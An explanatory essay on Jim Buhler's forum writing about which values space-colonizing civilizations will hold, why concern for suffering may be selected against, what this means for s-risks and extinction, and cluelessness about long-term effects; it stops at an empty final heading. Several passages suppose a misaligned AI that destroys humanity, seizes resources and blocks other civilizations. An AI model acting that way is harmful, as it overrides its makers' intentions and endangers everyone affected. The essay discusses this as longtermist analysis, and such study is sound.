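# Jim Buhler on value selection in space-colonizing civilizations and cluelessness about the long-term future

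## Buhler's question and the grabby values selection thesis

Jim Buhler is a researcher who writes about which values the most powerful future civilizations will hold, and whether people today can tell if their actions make the far future better or worse. Buhler posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Existential Risk Alliance funded most of Buhler's work on future values, which dates from 2023. From 2024, Buhler came to doubt that people can judge the long-term effects of what they do. By 2026, Buhler was at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, working on how to model the side effects of grants made by its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

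Most of this writing is about longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter especially much morally. Many longtermists work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Suffering could reach that scale because a civilization that settled other star systems could contain far more beings than have ever lived on Earth. A civilization is "grabby" if it is prone to expand and take control of resources in space, and the word applies to agents and values too. Value lock-in is the point at which the values controlling a civilization become fixed.

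Buhler's *What values will control the Future?* is a sequence of five posts published from March to July 2023. Buhler asks which values we should expect powerful civilizations to have, and what the answer means for longtermists deciding what to work on.

John Danaher named this kind of inquiry in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), which defines it as a systematic and explicit study of the "axiological possibility space" open to human and post-human civilizations, and of how a civilization might move within it. (Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad.) Danaher complains that people who study the future often expect enormous changes in technology but assume that values will stay roughly the same. Yet for most of history most societies thought slaves and women morally inferior, and the shift away from that view took less than two centuries. Danaher promises only scenario planning about where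 values might go, whereas Buhler wants something closer to a forecast.

In the opening post, *Predicting what future people value*, Buhler argues that trying to predict our descendants' values is not a waste of time, as it would be if they were bound to either share our values or have unpredictable ones. Buhler replies to this objection that values have kept changing throughout history, that we have no reason to think they will stop changing with our generation, and that others have already made progress on predicting the direction of change. When a commenter asked what progress, Buhler pointed to the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had both explored how competition might eliminate some values and spread others, but conceded that neither had made "successful predictions". The case therefore depends on an argument about selection, without a track record to support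 it.

### The thesis

The grabby values selection thesis is that the civilizations and AIs controlling the most resources will hold expansion-friendly values more often than civilizations and AIs in general do. This follows because values differ in how strongly they favour expansion, and agents who favour it more will, all else equal, expand more. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and spread, since resources help with almost anything, but someone who values spreading for its own sake has more reason to expand quickly than someone who hates the thought of causing "space pollution".

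Buhler calls the thesis trivially true, and it is hard to disagree, but nobody knows how much it matters. The opening premise gives some reason to think it matters less, because the stronger everyone's reason to expand, the less their values affect who expands.

Selection could happen both within and between civilizations. Within a civilization, people or AIs with grabbier values gain control of more resources, and over time their values displace other values. Between civilizations, the grabbier ones take more territory.

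Early lock-in prevents selection within a civilization but not between civilizations. Selection within a civilization requires agents with different values, some tendency for values to pass from one generation or copy to the next, and time. If a government or an AI fixes a civilization's values before the race into space begins, there is no variety left to select from, however long the race lasts. The fixed values still affect how much territory the civilization takes from its neighbours, so selection between civilizations continues. Buhler thinks that without early lock-in, selection within civilizations matters far more than selection between them, because there is much more room for it. That seems right, since a civilization may hold billions of agents competing over thousands of generations, while each civilization as a whole gets roughly one chance to be selected.

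### Hanson's frontier

Buhler presents the thesis as a generalization of an older idea. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whoever lands at one first keeps it. Different strategies can compete because colonists vary enough in their values and colonies are free enough to act on them.

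Let x be the distance a lineage covers in one generation, T the time that takes, and G the number of surviving seeds one colony can expect to deliver to the next stop. If colonists at the front of the wave had G greater than 1, their numbers would grow, and some could give up a little of that growth to launch sooner or fly farther. Their descendants would then pull ahead. At a stable front, colonists therefore maximize x/T subject to G ≥ 1, and they end up exactly at G = 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Hanson concludes that colonists at the front will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

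Hanson assumes that the wave has been travelling long enough for selection to reach an endpoint, and then derives how colonists behave there. What matters for judging Buhler's thesis is how many generations selection takes to reach that endpoint, which is a separate question.

Hanson notes that most of the colonized volume will eventually lie far behind the front, and expects stragglers who keep their ancestors' preferences to spend their time chasing the wave. But they may not keep those preferences. A commenter on Buhler's *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023), another post in the sequence, argued that people in the interior may descend from fast expanders without being under the same pressure themselves. If values barely change over time, selection at the front has little variation to work on. If they change a lot, the front may fill up with ruthless expanders, but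 the vast interior will come to favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials. Buhler said he had no answer ready when the commenter first raised the interior. I don't think this defeats the thesis, but it narrows its scope, because the values of those who expand fastest may be quite different from the values of most beings in the future.

Coordination could further reduce the effect of selection. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the personalities of future colonists depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a lot from selection alone because genes, creatures and tribes compete with little large-scale coordination, which would not be true of a civilization that could bind its own colonists.

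### How strong is the selection?

Hardly anyone today feels this kind of pressure, but Hanson (2009) argues in *This is the Dream Time* that our era is the exception. Wealth per person has risen recently because income has grown faster than population, and rich people can hold beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. Hanson calculates that this growth can't last, because income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Some subgroups, such as the Hutterites, also keep having many children. Unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups eventually outgrow the economy, incomes fall to near subsistence, and behaviour becomes adaptive again.

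Buhler infers from this that selection within a civilization may be stronger than our comfortable experience suggests. But the exception for central controls is large, and a commenter on Hanson's essay thought free fertility an unreasonable assumption, since whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson admitted that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

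Small differences can still add up. In an invented example, two factions start with equal resources, and one grows 10% per period while the other grows 9%. After n periods, the ratio of the faster faction's resources to the slower one's is (1.10/1.09)^n. After 100 periods that ratio is about 2.5, and the slower faction still has more than a quarter of the total. After 1,000 periods it is about 9,250, and the slower faction has almost none of the total.

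So the outcome depends heavily on whether the compounding runs for 100 periods or 1,000. Lock-in would end it. If the factions fix their shares at period 100, the ratio stays at 2.5. Physical limits would end it too. Growth of 10% per period multiplies resources by about 10^41 over 1,000 periods, but the speed of light limits the volume a civilization can reach to growing with the cube of time. If two civilizations spread from distant origins at steady speeds that differ by 1%, and never meet, their volumes will differ by about 3% after a million years and also after a billion. A commenter made the related point to Buhler that, with a good enough engine, even slightly grabby civilizations would travel at close to the speed of light, about as fast as extremely grabby ones. Buhler thought this was a very good point.

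The amount of selection also depends on the length of each hop. Sandberg (2018) observes in *Space races* that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so evolutionary pressure has many generations to act on. Long-range colonization takes few generations. If the first ships can go straight to distant galaxies, the frontier may never go through a thousand rounds of selection.

### Would everyone converge on the moral truth?

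Selection can't favor some values over others if all advanced civilizations end up with the same ones. Some longtermists hope they will, by discovering what is objectively good. In a post on moral truth, Buhler argues that this would require seven things. A moral truth has to exist, and it has to be possible to find and recognize it. Agents then have to find something they take to be the truth, accept it however counterintuitive it is, be right about it, succeed in acting on it, and stick to it forever.

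Buhler attaches no probabilities to these conditions, and a long list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is if the requirements tend to occur together. Wei Dai raised a similar objection in a comment on the post. Dai suggested that "doing philosophy" may uncover truths of all kinds, and that a civilization may have to be good at it and act on the results to become truly powerful. Dai's example was that philosophy gave the West logic and science, and the West came to dominate the Earth. If Dai is right, selection would favour agents who follow the moral truth.

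Buhler granted that the later conditions might come with power, and said he had updated his view. But no amount of power makes a moral truth exist or makes it discoverable. Buhler also said that Dai's argument is strong only if the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal, is almost completely false. Another commenter answered that the thesis might be false of agents that natural selection produces and true of agents that some kinds of machine learning produce, which would leave both sides partly right. A third commenter questioned the historical example, saying that science gave the West better guns and ships, and that the conquests that followed included several genocides. That seems the better reading of the example, which shows that true beliefs about the physical world bring power but not that true beliefs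 about morality do.

Buhler thinks even a widely accepted moral truth might have little influence on which values spread through space, because its followers could be outcompeted. Suppose Denmark wants to do what the moral truth requires, while France just wants to occupy as much of space as possible. The French can put all their effort into spreading and arming themselves, but the Danes also have to spend some of theirs on "colonization safety", which means making sure that what they build in space is good. The Danes might even decide not to go if a conflict with France looked bad enough.

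This competitive argument is more general than the seven conditions, since it would apply to any scrupulous value system, true or false. Its obvious gap is that it doesn't explain why the Danes don't grab the territory first and worry about goodness afterwards.

### Colonizing first

Buhler thinks the better reason to expect weak selection is that agents of nearly every kind could see that they will lose out if they delay. They could then colonize as fast as possible and pursue what they care about once the race is over, so their values would make little difference to how much space they colonize.

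The researcher Carl Shulman worked out a version of the argument in 2012. He imagined two civilizations that start expanding at about the same time in an otherwise empty region. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman expects both to use self-replicating probes, which would have to carry an AI, star catalogues and a large store of technical knowledge anyway. An extra instruction to start producing welfare later might add one part in a billion to the data. Most of a probe's mass is engine, fuel and machinery, so the delay would be even smaller, perhaps one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is less than the effect of stray meteorites and uneven distances between stars.

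Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the race ends long before that lag matters. With unlimited room, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond. The Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed early on, as the Locusts do, and stop when there was little left to claim. They wouldn't have to turn into Locusts along the way, because digital probes can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes mutation far rarer than in living things.

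Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else at first, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader was less sure that anyone would pay to launch probes with such instructions, or that settled systems could defend themselves without devoting all their resources to it.

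Buhler finds Shulman's case thought-provoking but "far from unassailable", and concludes that the strength of selection depends on which values one compares. I would distinguish values by how much they affect the resources needed to travel through space.

 

The Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by waiting, because for them colonization itself is harmless and what they value comes later. An agent who objects to something that colonizing involves can't wait until afterwards to act on the objection, and concern for suffering may lead to such an objection. One commenter imagined a civilization that abhorred covering half its planets with computer chips but could reach the most advanced technology only by doing so. If there were other routes to that technology, the civilization could take one of them, but otherwise rivals without the objection would overtake it.

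### What AI changes

Buhler expects that advanced AI might make selection within a civilization particularly fast and strong. But it might also end that selection before it has properly begun, if the first very capable system fixes the values of everything that comes after. Buhler says a sudden lock-in of this sort, within years or decades, is probably the most credible way for our successors to end up with values much like ours.

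However, lock-in might not preserve our values. Will Aldred, commenting on the thesis, pointed out that some spacefaring civilizations will presumably be AIs whose goals differ from their makers' goals. Natural selection and culture will have shaped the makers' values for a very long time, and a failed attempt to pass those values on would undo some of that influence. Aldred therefore expects the goals of such AIs to be spread more evenly over all possible values. Selection between civilizations would still apply to them.

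Another commenter guessed that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The people competing to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, seemed to the commenter grabbier than average, but not drastically so, and the trend could reverse if, say, the US government nationalized the projects. Buhler asked whether this assumed that an AGI's values would stay fixed once it was running. If the AGI were corrigible, meaning that its overseers could still correct it and change what it pursued, its values might change, and human values would then keep competing through it. The commenter wasn't sure they had assumed this. They said strong selection seems to require many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence, and asked where that would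 come from.

Buhler answered with a scenario involving "pure grabbers", who value expansion more or less for itself, and "safe grabbers", who want it only if it is done safely. Suppose the AGI helps each group in proportion to its size. The groups might race each other into space, in which case the pure grabbers should win, all else equal, for the same reason that a lab that cares only about capabilities should beat one that also cares about safety. Or the safe grabbers might join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer and be pushed out for slowing it down, until only the complacent ones remained. Buhler added that selection looks weak at present because nobody has started colonizing space.

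The story shows how selection could restart after AGI, but as Buhler acknowledged, the race happens only if the AGI's values are not locked in and the system is more or less corrigible and aligned with its creators. The overseers also have to remain rivals. If a few people control a corrigible AGI, they could agree to divide up space and have it enforce the agreement, which would stop the pure grabbers' advantage from compounding.

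## Why concern for suffering may be selected against, and what follows for s-risks and AI

Colonizing space could cause suffering, so agents who object to suffering may have to act on that objection while they are still competing to colonize it. In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler (2023) infers that, all else equal, the civilizations and AIs that expand most will care relatively little about suffering. Buhler calls this the upside-focused colonist curse. "Upside-focused" agents care about the good things they could create in space and ignore the bad things they might cause in the process.

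### The disvalue penalty

In Buhler's example, two groups compete for the same planet, solar system or larger region. One group holds "humane values", meaning it values things like pleasure and disvalues suffering. The other group consists of "positive utilitarians", who value things like pleasure and disvalue nothing. The humane group expects that if it maximized value while ignoring side effects, it would cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value. It considers one unit of suffering bad enough to cancel one unit of value.

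An agent's disvalue penalty is the disvalue, judged by its own values, that it would be responsible for in bringing about the most value it can. The humane group's penalty is x/10. The positive utilitarians' penalty is 0 because they don't count suffering as bad, even if they would cause as much of it as the humane group. They can start colonizing right away, while the humane group has reason to spend time and resources working out how to avoid causing too much suffering, and whether to colonize at all. A group that gave suffering more weight would have a higher penalty and even more reason to hold back.

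Buhler doesn't calculate how far behind the humane group would fall, but the penalty implies an upper limit. Suppose that precautions would prevent all of the suffering but reduce the value the group could create by a share c. For each unit of value within reach, reckless expansion is worth 1 − x/10 to the group and careful expansion is worth 1 − c, so the group takes the precautions only if c is less than x/10. If x is 2, it would give up at most a fifth of the value. A higher penalty makes the group willing to give up more, but its actual loss depends on the precautions. If they reduce the value by only 1%, the group loses 1%, however much it hates suffering.

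Anyone who dislikes something faces some penalty, because their expansion could create more of it. Buhler imagines Bob, who likes buildings and dislikes trees. Bob's expansion could lead to more trees if an error changed his machines' goals, or if he provoked a rival into growing trees to spite him. Suffering is harder to avoid than trees. Negative reinforcement, which trains a system with something like pain, may be useful for many tasks. Pleasure and suffering also resemble each other more than buildings and trees do, so a small mistake in a project to create pleasure could produce suffering. And the technology for creating a lot of value could help sadistic or vengeful people create suffering on purpose.

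On the other hand, a humane civilization that expanded could relieve suffering it found elsewhere. Buhler thinks that causing suffering is far easier than relieving suffering caused by other civilizations, and that expansion would therefore still raise s-risks overall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They suggest the universe may already contain a lot that we would find bad on reflection, and that future agents could improve it, though they call the topic highly speculative. If they are right, some agents would colonize space because they care about suffering, and the race to do so would select against them less strongly.

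### Could caring agents keep up?

Humane agents might colonize first and prevent suffering later, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians postpone creating happy lives until they have claimed their territory. Buhler accepts that patient agents could put off working out how to create happy minds without incidental suffering, because they do no harm by waiting. But he thinks they couldn't leave every s-risk until later, and he compares trying to do so to building powerful AI first and making it safe afterwards.

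Humane agents would need a plan for conflict before they meet anyone, because a civilization at war might deliberately bring about what its opponent hates most. They would also have to find substitutes for simulations and subprograms that suffer before launching, since these might be useful for colonization itself. The commenter who imagined covering planets with computer chips, on Buhler's previous post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, gave suffering subprograms as the more realistic case. The commenter also noted that civilizations that disliked suffering could still keep up if they accepted it in order to claim resources first.

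Humane agents also have more to lose if their values drift or somebody hacks them, because a system designed to produce happiness might produce suffering instead. Buhler calls this a near miss. Shulman's redundant copies and error-correcting codes would handle random drift using few resources, but a deliberate attack is harder to guard against.

Buhler also thinks attitudes may make agents who care about suffering less likely to colonize space. People who worry about suffering today tend to doubt that colonizing space is good, and Buhler suspects that this is somewhat true of our successors and of aliens too. The extension to aliens is a guess, since our only evidence comes from humans. Humane agents may also mind the suffering they cause more than the suffering they fail to prevent, which would make them less inclined to colonize.

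Any one of these points would show that caution is a disadvantage, but a disadvantage that matters against one kind of rival may be negligible against another. Suppose a civilization pauses for 1,000 years to settle these questions and then expands at nearly the speed of light. Its frontier will always be about 1,000 light-years behind where it would have been, which hardly matters against a rival that started a billion light-years away. But a rival faction on the same planet could use those 1,000 years to claim every star nearby. One-off precautions are therefore a much more serious handicap within a civilization than between civilizations. Precautions that slow every hop, such as doing without a useful kind of software, would matter more between civilizations than one-off precautions would, because the lag would keep growing.

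Humane agents might instead join the positive utilitarians and push for caution from the inside. Buhler expects them to fare no better than the "safe grabbers" who join the "pure grabbers". That is plausible if all they can offer is delay. But *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk first written in 2011, proposes a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue space colonization in exchange for stronger safety measures. This could work as long as the would-be colonizers need the cooperation of those who want to reduce suffering, which is probably a reason to make the bargain early.

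Charlie Guthmann, a commenter, questioned whether the expanders would be free to leave. Guthmann guessed that if a valuable island appeared in the ocean today, no country would let another claim it. A government could likewise forbid unlicensed colonization without colonizing anything itself, and might send military probes to hold territory and keep it empty. Guthmann conceded that a short lapse in control might let out colonists whom nobody could then stop, and that the outcome depends on how advanced each side's technology is. Buhler does not specify the technology in the example.

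The third objection is that a race works against every value other than pure expansion, not concern for suffering in particular. Buhler agrees that positive utilitarians are also at some disadvantage, but thinks theirs is much smaller. They want to fill as many stars as possible with value, which gives them a strong reason to expand, and they can postpone nearly everything that would slow them down. Buhler's claim is therefore narrower than what the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "value erosion", in which intense competition leads people to sacrifice any human value that conflicts with performance. It is also easier to defend, because it requires only that concern for suffering be a greater disadvantage in the race than love of pleasure is.

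### What readers doubted

A reader called Daryl questioned whether preventing suffering makes it harder to spread one's values. Daryl argued that religious people put a lot of effort into practices that aren't meant to help them survive, yet seem to be happier and to have more children. Daryl also asked why concern for suffering still exists if selection works against it. Buhler replied that selection is unusually weak in Hanson's "dream time", and that religions would have spread less successfully if their followers had cared more about the suffering of the people they were converting.

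This is only a partial answer. People cared about suffering long before the dream time began, when selection pressure was much harsher. Compassion presumably survived because it helped people raise children and cooperate. Buhler's argument holds only if compassion would no longer help in a race between AI-run colonization projects, and its past usefulness doesn't settle whether it would.

A commenter called CMD questioned how much influence selection would have. Predicting the far future is very hard, so CMD was reluctant to believe without evidence that any one factor would dominate it. CMD suggested testing whether selection for expansion could explain important facts about our own history. Even strong selection often leaves a lot of variety, as it has in biology, human culture and machine learning, so grabby humans and grabby aliens might have values that differ in morally important ways.

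Guthmann replied that Buhler is predicting only one feature of the winners. Nobody could work out which animals live in a rainforest from a picture of the trees, but guessing that most of them are selfish would be much easier. Guthmann also pointed out that Buhler doesn't need any two civilizations to end up alike. Suppose three civilizations could win a region, and their victories would be worth 1, 2 and 3 units of value. If a human victory is worth 2 and the other two civilizations are equally likely to replace us, the expected value is 2 with or without humans, even though whichever civilization replaced us would have different values. CMD agreed with this correction, which weakens the objection about variety but doesn't show that selection is strong. Buhler was "deeply uncertain" about that too.

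Will Aldred suggested that suffering-focused agents might win by destroying regions of space instead of settling them. Buhler had hardly considered this, but he thought it was a more complex and fragile route to dominance than steady selection for upside-focused agents.

Another commenter, dotsam, offered an argument from the physicist David Deutsch for expecting the winning civilizations to be humane. Deutsch thinks that knowledge can keep growing only in a society that values tolerance, truth, rationality and optimism, because societies without these values become dogmatic and can't correct their mistakes. If expansion over very long periods requires new knowledge, the successful civilizations will have these values, and dotsam expects such societies to make moral as well as scientific progress. They would then value reducing suffering, or else have a good moral explanation of why reducing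 it isn't best.

Buhler replied to Daryl and Aldred, but not to CMD or dotsam. Deutsch's argument has weaknesses but deserved a reply. Open societies have made fast scientific progress while building factory farms, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people developed the technology for these farms because they wanted meat, not because they wanted to harm animals. Knowledge can also outlast the society that discovered it. A probe carrying everything needed for colonization could keep copying itself under the control of a thoroughly dogmatic AI, at least until it met a problem its makers had not solved.

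### Extinction and misaligned AI

The curse affects how much it matters whether humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humans die out, another species might develop a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left, or aliens might take the space we would have taken. They expect either outcome to be worse than colonization by our descendants. What we would want after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants' preferences should overlap with it more than other civilizations' would.

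They illustrate the consequences with two people. Ana expects human colonization to be bad and should expect colonization by others to be even worse, which gives her a reason to want humanity to survive. Chris expects human colonization to be good. He has less reason than before to worry about extinction if colonization by others would still be good, though less so, and more reason if it would be bad.

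Buhler accepts that humans may have better values in futures where nobody expands very much. But in the largest futures, selection should leave grabby humans and grabby aliens with similarly little concern for suffering. Their futures would be equally valuable only if two conditions hold. First, we must have no strong evidence that grabby aliens are less likely than grabby humans to value things like pleasure, as would be the case if sentience tends to arise in all advanced civilizations. Second, we must not prefer an outcome just because humans produced it. Buhler fully endorses the second condition but doesn't think the first is obviously true, so he concludes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument still has some force.

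The value of preventing extinction also depends on how much of our territory others would settle if we were gone. Suppose h is the value humanity would create in the region it could reach, a is the value others would create if they held all of it, and s is the share they would eventually settle. Preventing extinction is then worth h − sa. If grabby humans and aliens are equally good, a equals h and this becomes (1 − s)h. With s at two-thirds, preventing extinction is worth a third of what it would be if nobody else were coming. If nobody else is coming, s is 0, and it makes no difference how similar alien values are to ours. Aliens might also arrive much later than we would, as Buhler notes, and the delay would be a loss if what they create is good.

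For Ana, h is negative. She wanted humanity to survive because the alternative was even worse, and equal values take that reason away.

This reasoning applies to extinction from a cause such as an engineered pandemic, which would leave the region open to others. It doesn't apply in the same way to a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. Such an AI might destroy humanity, then gather resources and prevent new civilizations from emerging. It might also obstruct aliens who could otherwise have filled the region with whatever they valued, and force them into moral compromises. Buhler therefore exempts some cases of AI misalignment from the conclusion that existential risks matter less.

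If the AI keeps everyone else out and creates something worth m, preventing it is worth h − m. With m at 0 and s still at two-thirds, this is three times the value of preventing extinction. An earlier forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, also gets a ratio of about three. The ratio is lower for someone who values aliens less than humans or thinks the AI's future would be somewhat good, and higher for someone who thinks the AI's future would be bad. One reason to expect a bad future, given by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is that the AI might create many digital minds as tools and not care about their welfare. Maxime Riché, who has written about what alien civilizations would mean for longtermists, also considers releasing a misaligned AI strongly negative, and says that its values don't come from the same distribution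 as those of alien civilizations.

So the curse makes work on AI alignment more valuable relative to preventing other causes of extinction. But alignment doesn't remove the curse, because the people an aligned AI serves could still race each other into space. Such an AI does more good if those people agree on safeguards before the race begins.

### The case for working on s-risks

Buhler also concludes that longtermists have a reason to work on s-risks now. If upside-focused agents will control most of the future, we can to some extent rely on them to create things like pleasure, since they want to do so anyway, but not to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Few people work on s-risks today, and the curse suggests that even fewer will care about them later. People who care about s-risks now therefore have a comparative advantage in reducing them, provided that they find ways of doing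 so that last.

This inference requires selection to be strong enough to remove most concern for suffering, but not so strong that it removes concern for pleasure too. If it removed both, we couldn't rely on the winners to create anything good, and protecting the good parts of the future would be as neglected as preventing the bad parts. Buhler's answer to the third objection helps here, because if positive utilitarians lose very little in the race, there may be a wide range of selection strengths at which they survive and humane agents don't.

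Buhler suggests developing effective safeguards against near misses, so that upside-focused AIs don't have to spend a lot of resources preventing suffering. An agent with only a slight concern for suffering won't give up much to prevent it, but might use a safeguard that someone else had already made easy to use. Even a positive utilitarian has a reason to prevent near misses, since a star system full of suffering can't also be full of pleasure. Safeguards against useful programs that suffer would be harder to preserve, because an agent indifferent to suffering gains by removing any safeguard that slows it down. Buhler later came to doubt that anyone can tell whether work like this improves the far future overall.

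Riché, commenting on the post, raised a problem for the argument from neglect. If the curse is stronger, agents who care about suffering will control fewer resources, and fewer conflicts will cause suffering, because threatening to create suffering only works on someone who minds it. S-risks could then become both more neglected and less likely, and the two effects might cancel out.

Buhler called this a relevant consideration and first specified that the curse affects only "late" s-risks, those far enough in the future for selection to have taken effect. He then distinguished three cases. In the extreme case, selection goes beyond indifference and the winners come to value suffering, perhaps because they think it makes joy more real. All kinds of late s-risks are then both more neglected and more likely, so Riché's objection fails.

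In the strong case, the winners are roughly indifferent to suffering. Buhler thinks this is the case Riché had in mind, and agrees that s-risks from conflict become less likely. But near misses and suffering as a by-product could still happen. By-product suffering might even become more common, because indifferent agents have no reason to look for substitutes for useful programs that suffer.

In the weak case, the winners still care about suffering, but much less than we do. Late s-risks are again more neglected, and Buhler didn't know how this would affect conflict. Rivals could still gain something by threatening the winners with suffering, but the winners would have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

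## Why Buhler distrusts judgments about the far future

Buhler's case for working on s-risks depends on weighing opposing effects. *On Cluelessness*, a series of posts Buhler began in November 2024, explains why nobody may be able to do this well enough.

The worry comes from moral philosophy. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this delays you, her and many strangers by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some couple conceives. The consequences of your stopping then include everything that child does and the lives of the child's descendants. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to add up to almost nothing. If an action had a million independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total would average about 800 times that of a single effect.

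Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We should give both stories the same credence, or degree of belief, so they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. This relies on a principle of indifference, under which we divide our credence equally between possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, but Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true and clearly applies to the old lady case.

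In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so indifference doesn't apply.

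### Dogs and cats

In *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)*, Buhler (2024) wanted an example where readers wouldn't already favour one option. A billionaire will give almost all his wealth to either dog shelters or cat shelters around the world, and asks an adviser which is better for everyone, for all time. So much money would affect what people buy, how economies grow, how many animals live and perhaps whether there is a third world war. Buhler thinks the adviser has no idea which option is better, or whether either is better than not donating.

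Isaac Dunn agrees that we are clueless about the long run, but felt that the effects of the choice might cancel out and not matter to the far future. Another reader, OscarD, thought the long-term effects could be roughly the same in expectation, which would make this a simple case. Greaves's reasoning answers Dunn's view, because the actual effects of such a donation would almost certainly not cancel out. But OscarD could accept that the two futures would differ enormously and still see no systematic reason for dogs or cats to lead to the better one.

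Buhler had hoped readers would find washing out impossible, and admitted that other causes might make a better example. Buhler still thought the case was complex, but conceded that this wasn't obvious and that it was "a problem". OscarD suggested a choice between vaccine research and clean energy research, where the systematic differences are easier to see. Buhler liked this but worried that most longtermists would think they knew the answer. Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

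Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that the question was hopeless. He guessed that if good thinkers spent months on the question of dogs and cats, they would lean one way, and that switching the donation would be worth more than a cent but probably less than $100. On this view, we are clueless because finding the answer would take more effort than it is worth. Buhler granted that it wasn't obvious that the adviser was ignorant about whether to donate at all.

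### Why unknown effects may not cancel out

A better example of complex cluelessness is whether an alien civilization that replaced ours would do better or worse than we would. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, notes that such a civilization would probably be more advanced than ours and in many ways wiser, which is a reason to expect it to do better. But selection for expansion may have left it with little concern for suffering. There are probably other reasons that nobody has thought of.

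Buhler thinks our credence that the aliens would do better should be indeterminate, meaning that it is not a single number, because we have evidence on both sides and can't weigh it. He thinks that settling on 50%, on the grounds that these reasons cancel out, misapplies the principle of indifference. A credence of 50% suits a fair coin because we can expect to win half our bets on it, and we have no such expectation about the aliens.

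The difference affects decisions. Suppose for simplicity that if we went extinct, aliens would settle all the space we would have settled, and that a human future is worth 1 while an alien future would be worth either 2 or 0. If p is the credence that the alien future would be worth 2, preventing extinction is worth 1 − 2p. At exactly 50% this is 0, so an extra benefit of 0.01 from survival would make preventing extinction worthwhile. If the evidence allows any p from 30% to 70%, the value lies anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and could still be positive or negative after adding 0.01.

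Some people think we can learn something about the effects we can't see from the ones we can. Brian Tomasik, whose work Buhler quotes, gives the example of starting fights with strangers. Nearly every consideration we can think of counts against it, so the ones we haven't thought of probably do too. Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument about dogs and cats. If we came across considerations at random, the known ones would be representative of the rest. He said our sampling is surely biased, but we have no reason to think the bias misleads us on average.

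Buhler replies that the considerations we find and can estimate may be unusual, and that we can't tell which way the bias runs. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because a weak correlation would survive on average if the bias were as likely to help as to mislead. But assuming that the two are equally likely means applying the principle of indifference, which Buhler rejects for biases as he does for aliens. Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers might one day test for the correlation by having AI systems predict outcomes in a complex simulated world.

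The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) also proposes, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. A commenter objected that humanity's visible effects include vast harm to farmed animals, so the principle would count in favour of extinction. Since Chappell doesn't draw that conclusion, the commenter took the principle to be just one more consideration to weigh among others.

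Cotton-Barratt disagreed more deeply about indeterminate credences. He was willing to call a credence imprecise when nobody has thought hard enough to narrow it down, but he didn't see what else the range was supposed to represent. His example was a bet that loses $1 if the 20th digit of pi is odd and wins $2 if it is even. Without calculating the digit, he would put the probability of each outcome near 50% and take the bet.

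Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length on cluelessness, agreed about the bet, because nothing we know favours odd or even, but offered a harder case. Sally has an unexplained gift for guessing whether digits are odd or even. She is right 70% of the time overall, about 95% when ecstatic and only 10% when very sad, but she has never tried a digit before the millionth. She says the 20th is odd. She has recently won a promotion and had an important flight cancelled. DiGiovanni would accept any credence between roughly 40% and 75% that she is right, and thinks picking one number would be arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt replied that more thought might narrow the range, and that we often can't tell whether it would eventually narrow to a single number. That may be so, but someone who has to act before then still has only the range to go on.

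### The evolutionary argument

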